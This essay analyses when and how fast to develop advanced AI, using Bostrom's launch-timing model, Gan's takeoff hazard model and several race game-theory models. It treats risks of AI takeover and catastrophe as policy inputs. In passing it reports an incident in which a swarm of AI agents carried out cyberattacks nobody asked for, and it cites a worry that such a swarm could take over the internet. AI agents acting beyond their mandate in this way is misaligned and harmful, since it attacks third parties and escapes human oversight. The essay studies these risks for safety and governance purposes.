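The background hazard of 1/40 is a death rate for individuals. If what matters is whether humanity survives, only extinction and comparable disasters count as failures, because new people are born to replace those who die. Such disasters are far less frequent than individual deaths.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* uses this second measure. The state risks it lists add up to roughly 0.3 percent a century, so a year's delay seems to add very little risk compared with the percentage point of AI risk that a year of research is expected to remove. The article's best argument for haste is that an aligned superintelligence could protect people from other dangerous inventions, such as engineered pathogens. To allow for these, the middle row of the table assumes a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year and keeps everything else as in the worked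 case.

| What m measures | m per year | Cut-off | Best wait | Success, graded rule | Success, recognisable solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths of people now alive | 2.5% | 33% | 8 years | 55% | 67% |
| Extinction, including new technologies | 0.1% | 1.9% | 64 years | 92% | 98% |
| Extinction, from the listed state risks | 0.003% | 0.06% | 132 years | 99.5% | 99.9% |

Nobody knows whether safety research could keep removing 5 percent of the remaining risk for a century, so the waits in the lower rows aren't forecasts. But the choice of whom to count changes the wait more than the rate of safety progress did. Waits ranged from zero to less than ten years in the earlier table, and they range from 8 to 132 years here. People also disagree less about the value of recognising a solution when they can wait, because the graded rule then brings the risk close to zero anyway.

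The two measures conflict. In Bostrom's model, only about a fifth of the people now alive would still be living after 64 years. Interests also differ among people now alive. By the simple rule, a person who expects to live ten more years should want a launch today at a risk of 50 percent, while one who expects to live sixty should want to wait 14 years. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor generally have more to gain from an early launch, so a policy that gives priority to the worst off would make the launch earlier.

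By the same reasoning, people could wait longer for safety if treatments for ageing cut the ordinary death rate before the launch. Bostrom considers a case where the death rate falls to 1/1,400 as soon as AGI exists. In the scenario from the previous table, with a starting risk of 80 percent, the best pause then grows from 6.3 years to 18 years. One reader objected that he considers only what would happen if such treatments came, and never estimates how likely they are without superintelligence. The criticism is fair, because any substantial chance of them would favour a longer wait.

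Even a small concern for future generations makes the best wait much longer. The reader who found the error in Bostrom's table also asked what would happen if people were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for those who come later. With a starting risk of 20 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, the best wait rose from 8 months to 11 years. The risk at launch would then be about 6 percent, compared with 19 percent after 8 months, and people now alive could still expect to live about 1,000 more years. Every wait in Bostrom's table grew by at least 4 years.

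Life expectancy changes very little for launch dates near the best one, while the risk of catastrophe keeps falling with further delay. In the worked case, waiting 20 years instead of 8.8 reduces life expectancy by 8 percent, from 774 years to 713, but cuts the risk at launch from 32 to 18 percent. Waiting 20 years is still slightly better for people now alive than launching today. Someone who accepts nearly all of Bostrom's moral assumptions therefore has good reason to launch much later than his model implies.

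### Objections and replies

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström, who counts Bostrom among his main influences on AI, criticizes the paper's moral assumptions. He finds it striking that Bostrom, whose earlier work did much to establish concern for the far future, now considers only the interests of people alive today. Bostrom's paper states this restriction openly and leaves the interests of future people for later work. Häggström sees this deferral as a way of avoiding responsibility for advice that others may act on. He thinks researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish first, especially if the later work might come too late.

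His second objection is that Bostrom measures people's well-being and mostly ignores their preferences. Many people want humanity to continue after their own deaths. Häggström expects that most would refuse even a 1 percent chance of being killed by AI in exchange for living to 1,000. He offers no survey, but Bostrom has no evidence that people would accept the exchange either. Häggström also points out that the model sometimes favours an immediate launch at a risk of 95 percent, though in Bostrom's basic table this happens only if safety work makes no progress.

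The third objection concerns consent. Häggström doesn't require everyone on Earth to agree, since that would amount to a complete ban, but he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a risk. He criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. A better estimate of the best launch date wouldn't answer this objection, because the objection is about who may choose the date.

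Bostrom responded to similar points from readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. One of them, Jan Kulveit, objected that the comparison with surgery leaves out the patient's wishes and puts a social planner in charge. Bostrom replied that a patient can make the final decision and still benefit from an analysis of the trade-offs. He also said that he sees counting only existing people as one part of a more plausible view, worth working out separately, and that he wouldn't endorse it as the correct view overall. This answers the charge that he has abandoned future generations, but it means his dates can't serve as advice until somebody has worked out the other parts.

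Another reader argued that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled the future of humanity on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom answered that governments already spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live in the distant future. The reader agreed, but replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction. The effect of giving up a tenth of life expectancy supports the reader, since even a modest concern for the future is enough to delay the launch by years.

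Another objection concerns a footnote in which Bostrom allows the launch risk to stand for the expected share of people who die. A 32 percent chance that everyone dies then has the same effect on life expectancy as the certain death of a randomly chosen 32 percent of people. One reader found the second outcome plainly horrible and argued that the first is worse, because it might leave no survivors to carry on. Bostrom replied that the calculation shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, and that this doesn't make the risk acceptable. He added that deliberately killing people may be wrong in a way that allowing a risky technology isn't, even if the expected number of deaths is the same.

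The same reader worried that the launch would never happen, because each new generation would redo the calculation and choose to wait. That doesn't follow in the basic model. The cut-off depends only on m and g, so people who redo the calculation in five years will compare the same cut-off with a lower risk, and the remaining wait will be five years shorter.

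## Does slower development help when risk builds up along the way?

The launch rule assumed that a system does no harm before its launch. Without that assumption, slowing down affects risk in two opposite ways. Safety researchers get more time before stronger systems arrive, but people also spend longer living with the systems that already exist. Slower development lowers total risk only if the extra research time reduces risk by more than the longer exposure adds.

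Amodei's call in September 2026 to pace the frontier relies on the first effect. He gave two reasons for the timing. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). And in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, a swarm of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the entire internet. He proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

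His two reasons roughly match step risk and state risk. Recursive self-improvement quickly produces new systems with unknown properties, while the incident involved systems that were already running. Slower development would postpone the more capable swarm, but it would also keep today's systems, with whatever flaws they have, at the frontier for longer.

In November, Amodei followed up with proposed legislation and a first step at his own company, Anthropic. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it to improve future models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that this wait could grow over time. His proposed law would require a wait of 60 to 90 days, as Parekh notes in *AI* (2026). Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei still considers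 a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, so his case depends on what a partial slowdown can achieve.

### What a month of delay does

Gan's takeoff model follows a single developer from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that dominates top human experts. At full speed this takes 18 months. Capability rises slowly at first and then very fast, because compute doubles every six months and better models speed up research. The developer covers the second half of the capability scale in the last three months, which also contain three quarters of the cumulative hazard. The hazard rises from 0.0047 a month early on to 1.20 a month at the end. If that final rate lasted a month, the chance of catastrophe would be about 70 percent.

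Suppose the developer pauses capability research, carries on with safety research, and later resumes the same path where it left off. Gan compares the benefit and the cost of a short pause using three quantities. A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, m is the amount that safety research adds to S each month, and w is the current state risk per month. Then

value of a month = mA − w

The first term is the benefit. Because both kinds of hazard are multiplied by e^(−S), adding m to S reduces all future hazard by roughly a fraction m. The second term is the risk added by spending another month with the current system. It includes no step risk, because capability doesn't rise during a pause.

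At the start of the takeoff, A is 1.386 and w is 0.00235. If the developer keeps 5 percent of its compute on safety, m is 0.086 in the scenario, so a month's pause lowers cumulative hazard by 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.00235, or 0.117. The table extends this calculation to later dates using the model's equations. Its last column shows the value of m at which a pause would leave cumulative hazard unchanged.

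| Pause starts in month | Later hazard removed, mA | Exposure added, w | Value of a month | Break-even m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.117 | 0.002 |
| 12 | 0.106 | 0.018 | 0.088 | 0.014 |
| 15 | 0.090 | 0.051 | 0.039 | 0.049 |
| 17 | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 | 0.277 |

The value of pausing becomes negative at month 15.9. By then the current system is already dangerous, and less development remains for new knowledge to make safer. The date depends on how the developer uses the compute that the pause frees. If it moves research compute into safety, learning is 2.16 times as fast as usual, and pausing is worthwhile until month 16.7. If all compute goes to serving customers, learning is half as fast as usual, and pausing is worthwhile only until month 14.8.

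The last column also shows which conclusions depend on the assumed productivity of safety research. An immediate pause would lower the risk even if research were only a fiftieth as productive as the scenario assumes, but a pause in month 15 would raise the risk if research were half as productive as assumed.

Developers can also slow down without stopping. Starting from full speed, a small cut in research compute that delays completion by a month lowers cumulative hazard by 0.108 through learning and raises it by 0.026 through exposure, according to Gan. If the same total danger were concentrated in a nine-month takeoff, learning would lower hazard by about as much, but exposure would raise it by 0.064. Slowing down is less valuable when the takeoff is short because each month at a given level of capability is more dangerous.

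### When the extra time teaches nothing

If safety research produces nothing, m is zero and the value of a month is −w. Suppose all the danger is state risk, at a constant rate of 0.02 a month. Development carries a 30 percent risk of catastrophe if it takes 18 months and a 51 percent risk if it takes 36. If all the danger is step risk instead, the total risk is the same at any speed, because the developer takes the same steps. With a mixture of the two, slowing down evenly raises the total risk.

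In Gan's scenario, cutting capability research from 50 to 7.7 percent of compute lengthens the takeoff from 18 months to 30. If safety research does nothing, this slowdown raises the risk from 75 to about 80 percent. Another policy would bar companies from using their newest models for AI research. With a lag of 21 months and no safety learning, that policy raises the risk to about 92 percent, because it adds most of the extra time late in the takeoff, when state risk is highest.

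A pause can instead lower the risk, even if nobody learns anything from it. Compute keeps growing while the developer waits, so the developer later passes through the dangerous levels faster than it would have without the pause. A 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 of cumulative hazard during the wait and removes 0.201 later, which lowers the risk from 75 to 70 percent. A pause without learning raises the risk if it starts at month 12.8 or later.

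This benefit depends on the assumption that step risk is determined by how far capability moves and not by how fast. If rushing leaves developers less time to notice warning signs, catching up after a pause could be more dangerous than never having paused. The AI Futures Project similarly worries that compute built up during an international agreement could cause a very fast takeoff once the agreement ends. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) shows that compute growth can also make a pause between countries harder to sustain.

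### Where the 75 and 40 percent come from

In the earlier example, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk from 75 to about 40 percent if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes. Both percentages are inputs to the model, so the drop is not a finding in favour of pausing.

These figures come from a worked example that the AI Futures Project published in August 2026. In the example, outside assessors estimate that a full-speed takeoff would take 1.5 years and carry a 75 percent risk of an irreversible AI takeover. They expect a system of risk limits to reduce that risk to around 40 percent while the United States stays ahead of China. The proposal gives the figures "for the sake of example", and its authors say they are highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment.

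Gan took the 75 percent as the risk at full speed and then chose m so that a 12-month pause would leave a risk of 40 percent. The 40 percent originally described a different policy, in which the government caps each company's assessed risk, and Gan acknowledges that treating this policy as a 12-month pause is a modelling assumption. The same calculation would have given an m of 0.037 if the AI Futures Project had guessed 60 percent instead of 40, and 0.157 if it had guessed 20 percent. Because the model assumes that a year's pause would nearly halve the risk, it can't confirm this. It can only be used to work out what else would follow, such as how quickly a pause loses its value.

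The example's numbers are also only roughly consistent. It translates a 40 percent risk into about 1 percent a month for each of three companies. At that rate, the combined risk would reach 40 percent after 17 months, which is shorter than the full-speed takeoff that the limits are supposed to lengthen. For the total to be 40 percent over 30 months, each company's risk would have to average less than 0.6 percent a month.

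Gan also mentions lower estimates of the danger. One group of forecasters put the probability of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 percent, and the median AI researcher in surveys gives 5 to 10 percent. If the full-speed risk is 25 percent and the pause removes the same share of cumulative hazard, the risk falls to 10 percent, a reduction of 15 percentage points rather than 35.

### Whether to slow down early or late

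The AI Futures Project wants most of the extra time to come late, which seems to contradict the falling value of a month in Gan's model. Its reasons are that more capable AI systems can do more useful safety research and that moving too quickly is more dangerous at high levels of capability. It criticises fixed limits on research compute because most of the time they gain comes while systems are still relatively weak.

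Gan tested the first reason with a 12-month pause that moves research compute into safety. In the basic scenario, it is best to start the pause immediately, which lowers the risk from 75 to 15 percent. Starting immediately is still best if the productivity of safety research triples over the takeoff. Waiting becomes clearly worthwhile only if half of the early knowledge also becomes useless by the time the strongest systems arrive. It is then best to start in month 9.2, which leaves a risk of 27 percent, but an immediate pause is nearly as good, at 30 percent.

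This doesn't settle the disagreement, because the model doesn't include the second reason. If step risk rises more than proportionally with speed, slowing down through the last and fastest stretch would help more than it does in the model. The model also counts danger only until the takeoff ends. If strong systems remain dangerous afterwards, knowledge gained late can still prevent a lot of harm.

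The effect of a late pause on risk also depends on whether companies only stop building stronger systems or also switch off the ones they have. Gan assumes that the existing system stays in use. The AI Futures Project wants rules that would encourage companies to withdraw a misaligned model until they have good protections in place. If withdrawing the system removed all of its state risk, a month's pause in month 17 would reduce cumulative hazard by 0.057 instead of increasing it by 0.126.

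### A yes-or-no limit on a graded hazard

*Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who believes that no lab has "solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Pachocki hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until there are shared safety bars. Such a bar could mark the point at which the safety problem is solved, or it could be a threshold that people choose on a continuous scale of risk.

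Gan's paper on risk ceilings studies such a line, requiring that the hazard never exceed 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. It also requires that no capability milestone arrive more than 12 months late, because the AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. At full speed, the hazard passes the ceiling in month 13.1.

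A pause can greatly reduce the total risk and still break this rule, because the total risk depends on the hazard added up over the whole takeoff, while the ceiling applies to the hazard at its peak. The immediate 12-month pause that lowers the risk from 75 to 15 percent also cuts the final hazard from 1.20 to about 0.13 a month, which is still more than twice the ceiling. The pause would have to last 17.2 months to comply, but the deadline allows only 12.

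A developer can also obey the ceiling and still run a high total risk. If the hazard stayed at 0.0492 for 30 months, the probability of catastrophe would be 77 percent, slightly higher than at full speed without any rule. A limit on cumulative hazard would control the total risk directly.

The ceiling gives a graded model something that looks like a difficulty, D. Without any safety knowledge, the final system's state risk would be 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Keeping it below the ceiling requires

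S ≥ ln(57) ≈ 4.05

The developer must reach this amount by the end of the takeoff, just as a safety field in the binary model must reach D by the deadline. But this threshold depends on the ceiling the regulator chooses.

If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can both stay under the ceiling and meet the deadline. If it is at least 69 percent as productive, one policy that works is to spend all compute on safety for a year and then follow the original development path. After that year, compute has quadrupled, so capability research needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. At 69 percent productivity, this policy leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe, but customers get no service for 30 months.

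The ceiling also restricts when a pause can start, since a pause can't undo an earlier breach. The table shows this when research becomes three times as productive and half of the early knowledge is lost. All pauses last 12 months and move research compute into safety.

| Ceiling per month | Permitted starts | Best permitted start | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0492 | None | None | No permitted pause |
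| 0.15 | Months 13.5 to 15.8 | Month 13.5 | 32% |
| 0.30 | From month 8.5, until the ceiling is in breach | Month 9.2 | 27% |
| 0.50 | Before month 17.2 | Month 9.2 | 27% |

With a ceiling of 0.15, pauses that start before month 13.5 fail because too little of what researchers learn still protects the final systems, and those that start after month 15.8 fail because the hazard has already passed the ceiling. The developer therefore has to wait until month 13.5, although starting at month 9.2 would make a catastrophe less likely. Lowering the ceiling from 0.30 to 0.15 raises the total risk from 27 to 32 percent, at least if the developer can choose only among pauses of this kind.

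### If safety has a sharp threshold

Now suppose safety is all or nothing. Catastrophe is certain if S is below D when the takeoff ends, and doesn't happen otherwise. Safety research adds 0.086 to S each month, as in Gan's scenario. The table compares the two notions for pauses at the start of the takeoff, during which compute doesn't grow.

| Length of pause | S at the end | Risk, graded model | Risk if D = 2 | Risk if D = 4 |
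|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.55 | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 months | 1.81 | 66% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 months | 2.07 | 57% | 0% | 100% |
| 12 months | 2.58 | 40% | 0% | 100% |
| 36 months | 4.65 | 8% | 0% | 0% |

In the graded model, each extra month of delay lowers the risk, but by less than the month before. In the binary model, delay prevents the catastrophe only if it is long enough for the developer to reach the safety threshold. If D is 2, that takes six months. If D is 4, it takes more than 28 months, so even a full year has no effect. A short delay is therefore very valuable for a developer who would otherwise finish just below the threshold, but useless for one who would finish far below it.

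If nobody knows D, the expected benefit is smooth again, for the reasons given earlier. But the cost of waiting can still differ between the two notions. In Gan's model, each month with an existing system brings a new chance of catastrophe, which makes late pauses harmful. In a model with a threshold at every level of capability, a system is safe for as long as S stays above the threshold for that level, so running it longer adds no risk. Late pauses then don't bring this harm, as long as S really is above the thresholds for the existing systems. In practice a system's circumstances change, for instance when users give it new tools, so a long safe record may not guarantee another safe month.

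Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, objects to Amodei's plan with an analogy that treats danger as a threshold. A driver in thick fog is somewhere near the Grand Canyon but can't see the edge. Häggström argues that slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour isn't enough and that the driver has to stop. After reading about the 14-day wait, Häggström decided that 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50.

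The objection is right if the fog doesn't thin, because a slower car then goes over the same edge a little later. If the fog is lifting, a slower car will have travelled less far by the time the driver can see. Stopping keeps the passengers safe while the car stands still, but it also depends on the view improving if they are to drive on safely. Häggström and Amodei therefore disagree partly about how much researchers can learn while development is slowed, which the metaphor leaves out.

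As a rough estimate based on Gan's scenario, the 14-day wait would lower the risk from 75 to 73.6 percent if it stopped all capability research at the start of the takeoff. Häggström supposes six more generations of models, which would mean 84 days of waiting. If all of those days came at the start, the risk would fall to about 67 percent. The real effect would probably be smaller, because Anthropic can continue capability research with older models during each wait and most of the waits would come later. In the threshold model, a single 14-day pause would add only 0.04 to S, so it would prevent a catastrophe only if S would otherwise have fallen short of D by 0.04 or less.

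## Do competing developers behave differently under the two notions?

So far we have considered a single developer that decides when to pause or launch. A developer with rivals may lose the race if it takes more care than they do, so it is tempted to take less. How strong this temptation is depends on how much safety it would lose by taking slightly less care.

### Choosing how careful to be

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model of an AI race, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. Each team values its own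 safe win at 1, a rival's safe win at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e measures the enmity between teams.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and all n teams choose the same safety level p. A team that lowers its level by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth e × p. The cut also makes its AI riskier by ε, but this matters only if the team wins, which has probability 1/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

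p = μ/(en), or 1 if that is smaller

With two teams, μ = 1 and maximum enmity (e = 1), each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, the risk is 80 percent. No team wants a risk this high, but each small reduction in safety that leads to it benefits the team that makes it.

Knowing more about capabilities makes this race more dangerous. With two teams, maximum enmity and μ = 2, there is no risk if the teams know nothing about capabilities. The risk is 33 percent if each team knows only its own capability, and 42 percent if each knows both, because a leader who can see a rival close behind has to cut corners to stay ahead.

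Sharing the prize makes the race safer. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a promise by every team to donate part of any enormous profits, which narrows the gap between winning and losing. For two teams that know each other's capabilities, with μ = 1 and maximum enmity, the paper's formula gives a risk of 67 percent without the promise. The risk falls to 49 percent if both teams promise half the prize to causes they value 60 percent as much as their own profit.

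The same game works differently with a safety threshold, where total safety prevents disaster and anything less causes one with probability q. This variant is an inference from the model, and Armstrong and colleagues don't study it. If q is 1, nobody gains by cutting corners on safety, because a winner that does so causes a disaster and loses the prize.

Suppose q is lower in the earlier case of two teams with no information, μ = 1 and maximum enmity. A team that drops all precautions against a careful rival is sure to win and avoids disaster with probability 1 − q. If it stays careful, it has an even chance of a safe win. Mutual care is therefore stable if q is at least 50 percent. Mutual recklessness is also stable, because a careful team can't beat a reckless one. Moderate care disappears because it slows a team down without making it safer. The graded race ends with a 50 percent risk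 of disaster, while the threshold race ends with a risk of zero or q.

### Careful or careless, round after round

Some models give developers only two choices at a time but still make the risk graded. In *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), companies complete a number of development rounds and choose SAFE or UNSAFE in each. A company that chooses UNSAFE works v times as fast and avoids the cost of precautions, but may suffer a disaster that wipes out its gains. The probability of disaster is a maximum risk, r, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the company chose UNSAFE, so a company that does so in half the rounds runs half the maximum risk.

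Han and colleagues mostly compare companies that are always safe, companies that are always unsafe, and companies that start safe and then copy their opponent. If the final prize is near and much larger than the profits along the way, two conditions follow. Two unsafe companies finish v times as fast as two safe ones but keep the prize only with probability 1 − r. Being safe is therefore better for both if v(1 − r) < 1, or

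r > 1 − 1/v

Safe behaviour spreads only under a stricter condition. Companies copy strategies that do well on average against both kinds of opponent. Per round, and in units of the full prize, a safe company gets ½ against another safe one and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe company gets v(1 − r) against a safe one and half of that against another unsafe one. Safety does better if ½ > 1.5v(1 − r), or

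r > 1 − 1/(3v)

If cutting corners makes development 1.5 times as fast, these limits are 33 and 78 percent. Between these limits, companies would be better off if they all developed AI safely, but they end up cutting corners. Han and colleagues recommend regulation in this range and warn that it would be harmful below 33 percent. That warning is based only on the companies' payoffs, so it doesn't apply to a disaster that could kill people outside the race.

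The result also depends on who competes with whom. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues find much less unsafe behaviour when a few companies have many connections and most have few. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a version of the race with language models as players, in which only the winner faces its accumulated risk. Within a round, the unsafe choice is always better for the player, and any loss comes at the end of the race.

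In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), each country either pauses, which is completely safe, or races, which carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins. Unlike the model of Armstrong and colleagues, this one allows the harm of a catastrophe to exceed the value of winning. Suppose two countries are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and a small advantage matters a lot (an uncertainty parameter of 0.1). According to the paper's formulas, both countries race if the harm of a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times the value of winning, and both pause if it is more than 8.9 times that value. In between, each prefers to do what the other does, so a pause depends on each trusting the other to pause.

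Part of this trust depends on countries having only two options, pausing or racing. Suppose a catastrophe costs twice the value of the prize and the rival is pausing. The same formulas give a country a payoff of 0.50 for pausing and 0.45 for racing, so it pauses. But a small shortcut with a 5 percent risk would yield 0.53. So a pause that is stable when countries can only pause or race can break down when they can also take small shortcuts. Roussel and colleagues defend the two-way choice as closer to how governments decide, and suggest adding a third option in later work.

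The cost of a catastrophe can deter a developer only if holding back makes the catastrophe less likely, as pausing can here. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that even an existential catastrophe would deter nobody in a race where everyone bears its cost equally. Each player's payoff then includes the cost whoever moves first, so it cancels out of the comparison between moving first and letting a rival do so.

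### A moving threshold with risk above it

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader's restraint does reduce the danger. Two firms choose how fast to develop, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. Call the capability frontier's distance above this threshold the overshoot, z. The hazard is

- 0 if z ≤ 0;
- λ₀ + φ(z) if z > 0.

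The constant λ₀ is a jump in hazard at the threshold, while φ(z) starts at zero and rises with the overshoot z, at a constant or slowing rate. If λ₀ is the only term, safety is binary at any moment, although crossing the threshold creates a constant hazard rather than certain disaster. If only φ(z) is present, the hazard rises gradually from zero. The hazard is a state risk, so it continues during a pause until the threshold catches up.

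A firm's profit grows at the rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at the lower rate β as its rival's capability rises. A disaster ends both firms' profits, and this is the only harm from it that they care about. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also cared about the other harms.

To compare hazards of different shapes, they define the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth exactly as much to the firms as it is under the actual hazard. Their main theorem, for strategies that depend only on the current state of the race, has three cases:

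| Effective hazard | What is stable |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, while permanent pacing from a tie at the threshold is not |
| Between the two cutoffs | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, while racing is not |

The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth both firms get when they both race instead of both pacing. If the danger is smaller than this, either firm can do better by racing than by pacing, whatever its rival does. The upper cutoff is the growth a leader gives up by slowing while its rival keeps racing. If the danger is larger than this, a leader gains from slowing for a while even if its rival never slows, so mutual racing is unstable.

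Between the cutoffs, the outcome depends on what firms expect of each other. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader facing a rival that always races earns 0.340 per unit of current profit by pacing until the rival catches up and then racing again, compared with 0.345 by racing immediately. Both firms would earn more if both paced permanently, but neither can bring that about alone.

A second theorem covers firms that can reward and punish past behaviour. Even these rewards and punishments can't prevent a race that starts from a tie at the threshold if the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff and firms discount the future heavily enough.

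Secrecy makes pacing harder in the middle range. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, firms can sustain pacing only when the lag between developing a model and deploying it is short enough. With a longer lag, a firm that races in secret can build up a lead before its rival responds. They suggest that outside evaluators with access to internal models could shorten the lag.

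### What changes between a jump and a slope

Fudenberg and Koh prove that faster safety progress favours pacing for hazards of either shape. A faster threshold makes racing less dangerous, but it also reduces how much faster firms can grow by racing than by pacing, and the second effect is stronger. The shape of the hazard still determines how much safety progress can help end a race. The table shows the results of their formulas for their example values (α = 2, β = 1 and a discount rate of 3), which are illustrative, not estimates.

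| Speed of the threshold, g | Cutoffs for a pure jump | Cutoffs for a pure slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 and 1.0 | 2.9 and 7.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 and 0.2 | 2.2 and 4.8 |
| Approaching 1 | 0 and 0 | 2.0 and 4.0 |

The jump is a hazard per unit of time, and the slope is the hazard added by each unit of overshoot. With a jump of 0.3, only racing is stable when the speed of safety progress, g, is 0.5, but only pacing is stable when g is 0.9. Any jump, however small, eventually rules out racing as g approaches the firms' maximum speed. With a slope of 1.5, the firms race at every value of g. Faster safety progress keeps the overshoot small, which makes racing safer under a slope, but a jump adds the same hazard whatever the size of the overshoot.

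A jump of 0.9 and a slope of about 6.4 have the same effective hazard when g is 0.5, so both fall in the theorem's middle range, but they imply different behaviour and risks. The comparisons in the next three paragraphs are inferences from the formulas, except where a proof is mentioned.

Suppose the frontier passes the threshold by 0.01 and the leader then waits for safety to catch up. The resulting risk is 3.5 percent if danger jumps at the threshold and 0.13 percent if it rises gradually from zero. For an overshoot of 0.1, the figures are 30 and 12 percent. Small mistakes about where the threshold lies add much less risk when danger rises from zero. Real developers, unlike firms in the model, can't see the threshold and stop exactly at it, so they would have more reason to leave a margin if danger jumps than if it rises gradually.

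After a large overshoot, firms are more willing to return to the threshold with the slope than with the jump. If the two firms are level and already above the threshold, they prefer waiting to racing when the overshoot is less than about 0.06 with the jump, or about 0.65 with the slope. Going further past the jump adds no hazard, and during a long wait firms lose growth while remaining in danger. With the slope, racing on increases the danger, so they have a stronger reason to return.

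The shape also affects a leader that starts above the threshold with a rival behind it. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, with a pure jump, such a leader either stops advancing at once or races forever. With a slope, it may race a little further before it pauses. A short period of racing is therefore hard to interpret under a slope, because the leader may be about to pause or may race forever.

### How much of the speed comes from the contest

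Gan adds a contest between three companies to the takeoff model described earlier, which combines state and step risk in a graded mixture. A catastrophe caused by any company destroys the stakes of all three. Arriving earlier improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5.

In the baseline, racing companies develop at the full speed described earlier, so the takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. A common rule that maximises their joint payoff would cut the share of compute used for capability research from 50 to 0.06 percent, lengthen the takeoff to 69 months and lower the risk to 6 percent. Gan set the strength of the contest so that the companies would race at full speed, whereas the results for the common rule follow from the model.

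Besides impatience, companies race because they compete for the prize and because each counts only a third of the danger that its speed adds for the industry. Gan measures the combined effect by how much cumulative hazard must fall before a company will accept a month's delay. Under the common rule, this threshold is 0.25 percentage points, which reflects the discount rate. For a racing company it is 8.3 points, of which 0.25 come from discounting, 0.5 from ignoring the danger to others and 7.5 from competing for the prize.

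The contest's share of the extra risk depends on which cause is removed first. If the contest is removed first, companies take 55 months and run a 12 percent risk, which closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If companies first count all the danger they create, the risk falls to 33 percent, and then removing the contest closes 39 percent of the original gap. The order matters because a company that ignores two thirds of the danger also responds more strongly to the prize. The two shares average 65 percent. If the full-speed risk is 25 percent instead of 75, the shares are 69 and 20 percent, with an average of 44 percent, so the contest no longer explains most of the gap on average.

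One company's restraint reduces the risk much less than a rule for everyone does. If one company adopts the common rule's research share, its rivals only cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent. This lowers the risk to 57 percent, achieving about a quarter of the common rule's reduction. Requiring more safety research also helps less than expected. If all companies must put 25 percent of their compute into safety instead of 5, they raise capability research to 75 percent in response.

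A sharp threshold would change the value of these policies. The table keeps Gan's timings but assumes, as in the previous section, that catastrophe is certain if any company finishes with a safety stock S below the difficulty D, and doesn't happen otherwise. The last three columns are calculated from the model, and Gan doesn't report them.

| Policy | First finish | Risk, graded model | S at first finish | Risk if D = 2 | Risk if D = 4 |
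|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 18 months | 75% | 1.55 | 100% | 100% |
| One company holds back | 20 months | 57% | 1.73 | 100% | 100% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 30 months | 47% | 2.58 | 0% | 100% |
| No contest | 55 months | 12% | 4.74 | 0% | 0% |
| Common rule | 69 months | 6% | 5.94 | 0% | 0% |

One company's restraint lowers the risk by 18 percentage points in the graded model but does not lower it with either threshold, because the rivals still finish too early. The common rule, however, prevents the catastrophe.

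But developers who knew the threshold wouldn't keep to these timings. If D were 2, safety research at the baseline rate would reach it in month 23. A company that finished in month 18 would win the prize and immediately destroy it, so even fierce competition would give it no reason to hurry. Uncertainty about D would give it a reason, because finishing a month earlier improves its odds of winning, and the only downside is the chance that the missing month of safety research would have been enough to reach D.

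## Which notion fits what is known about alignment?

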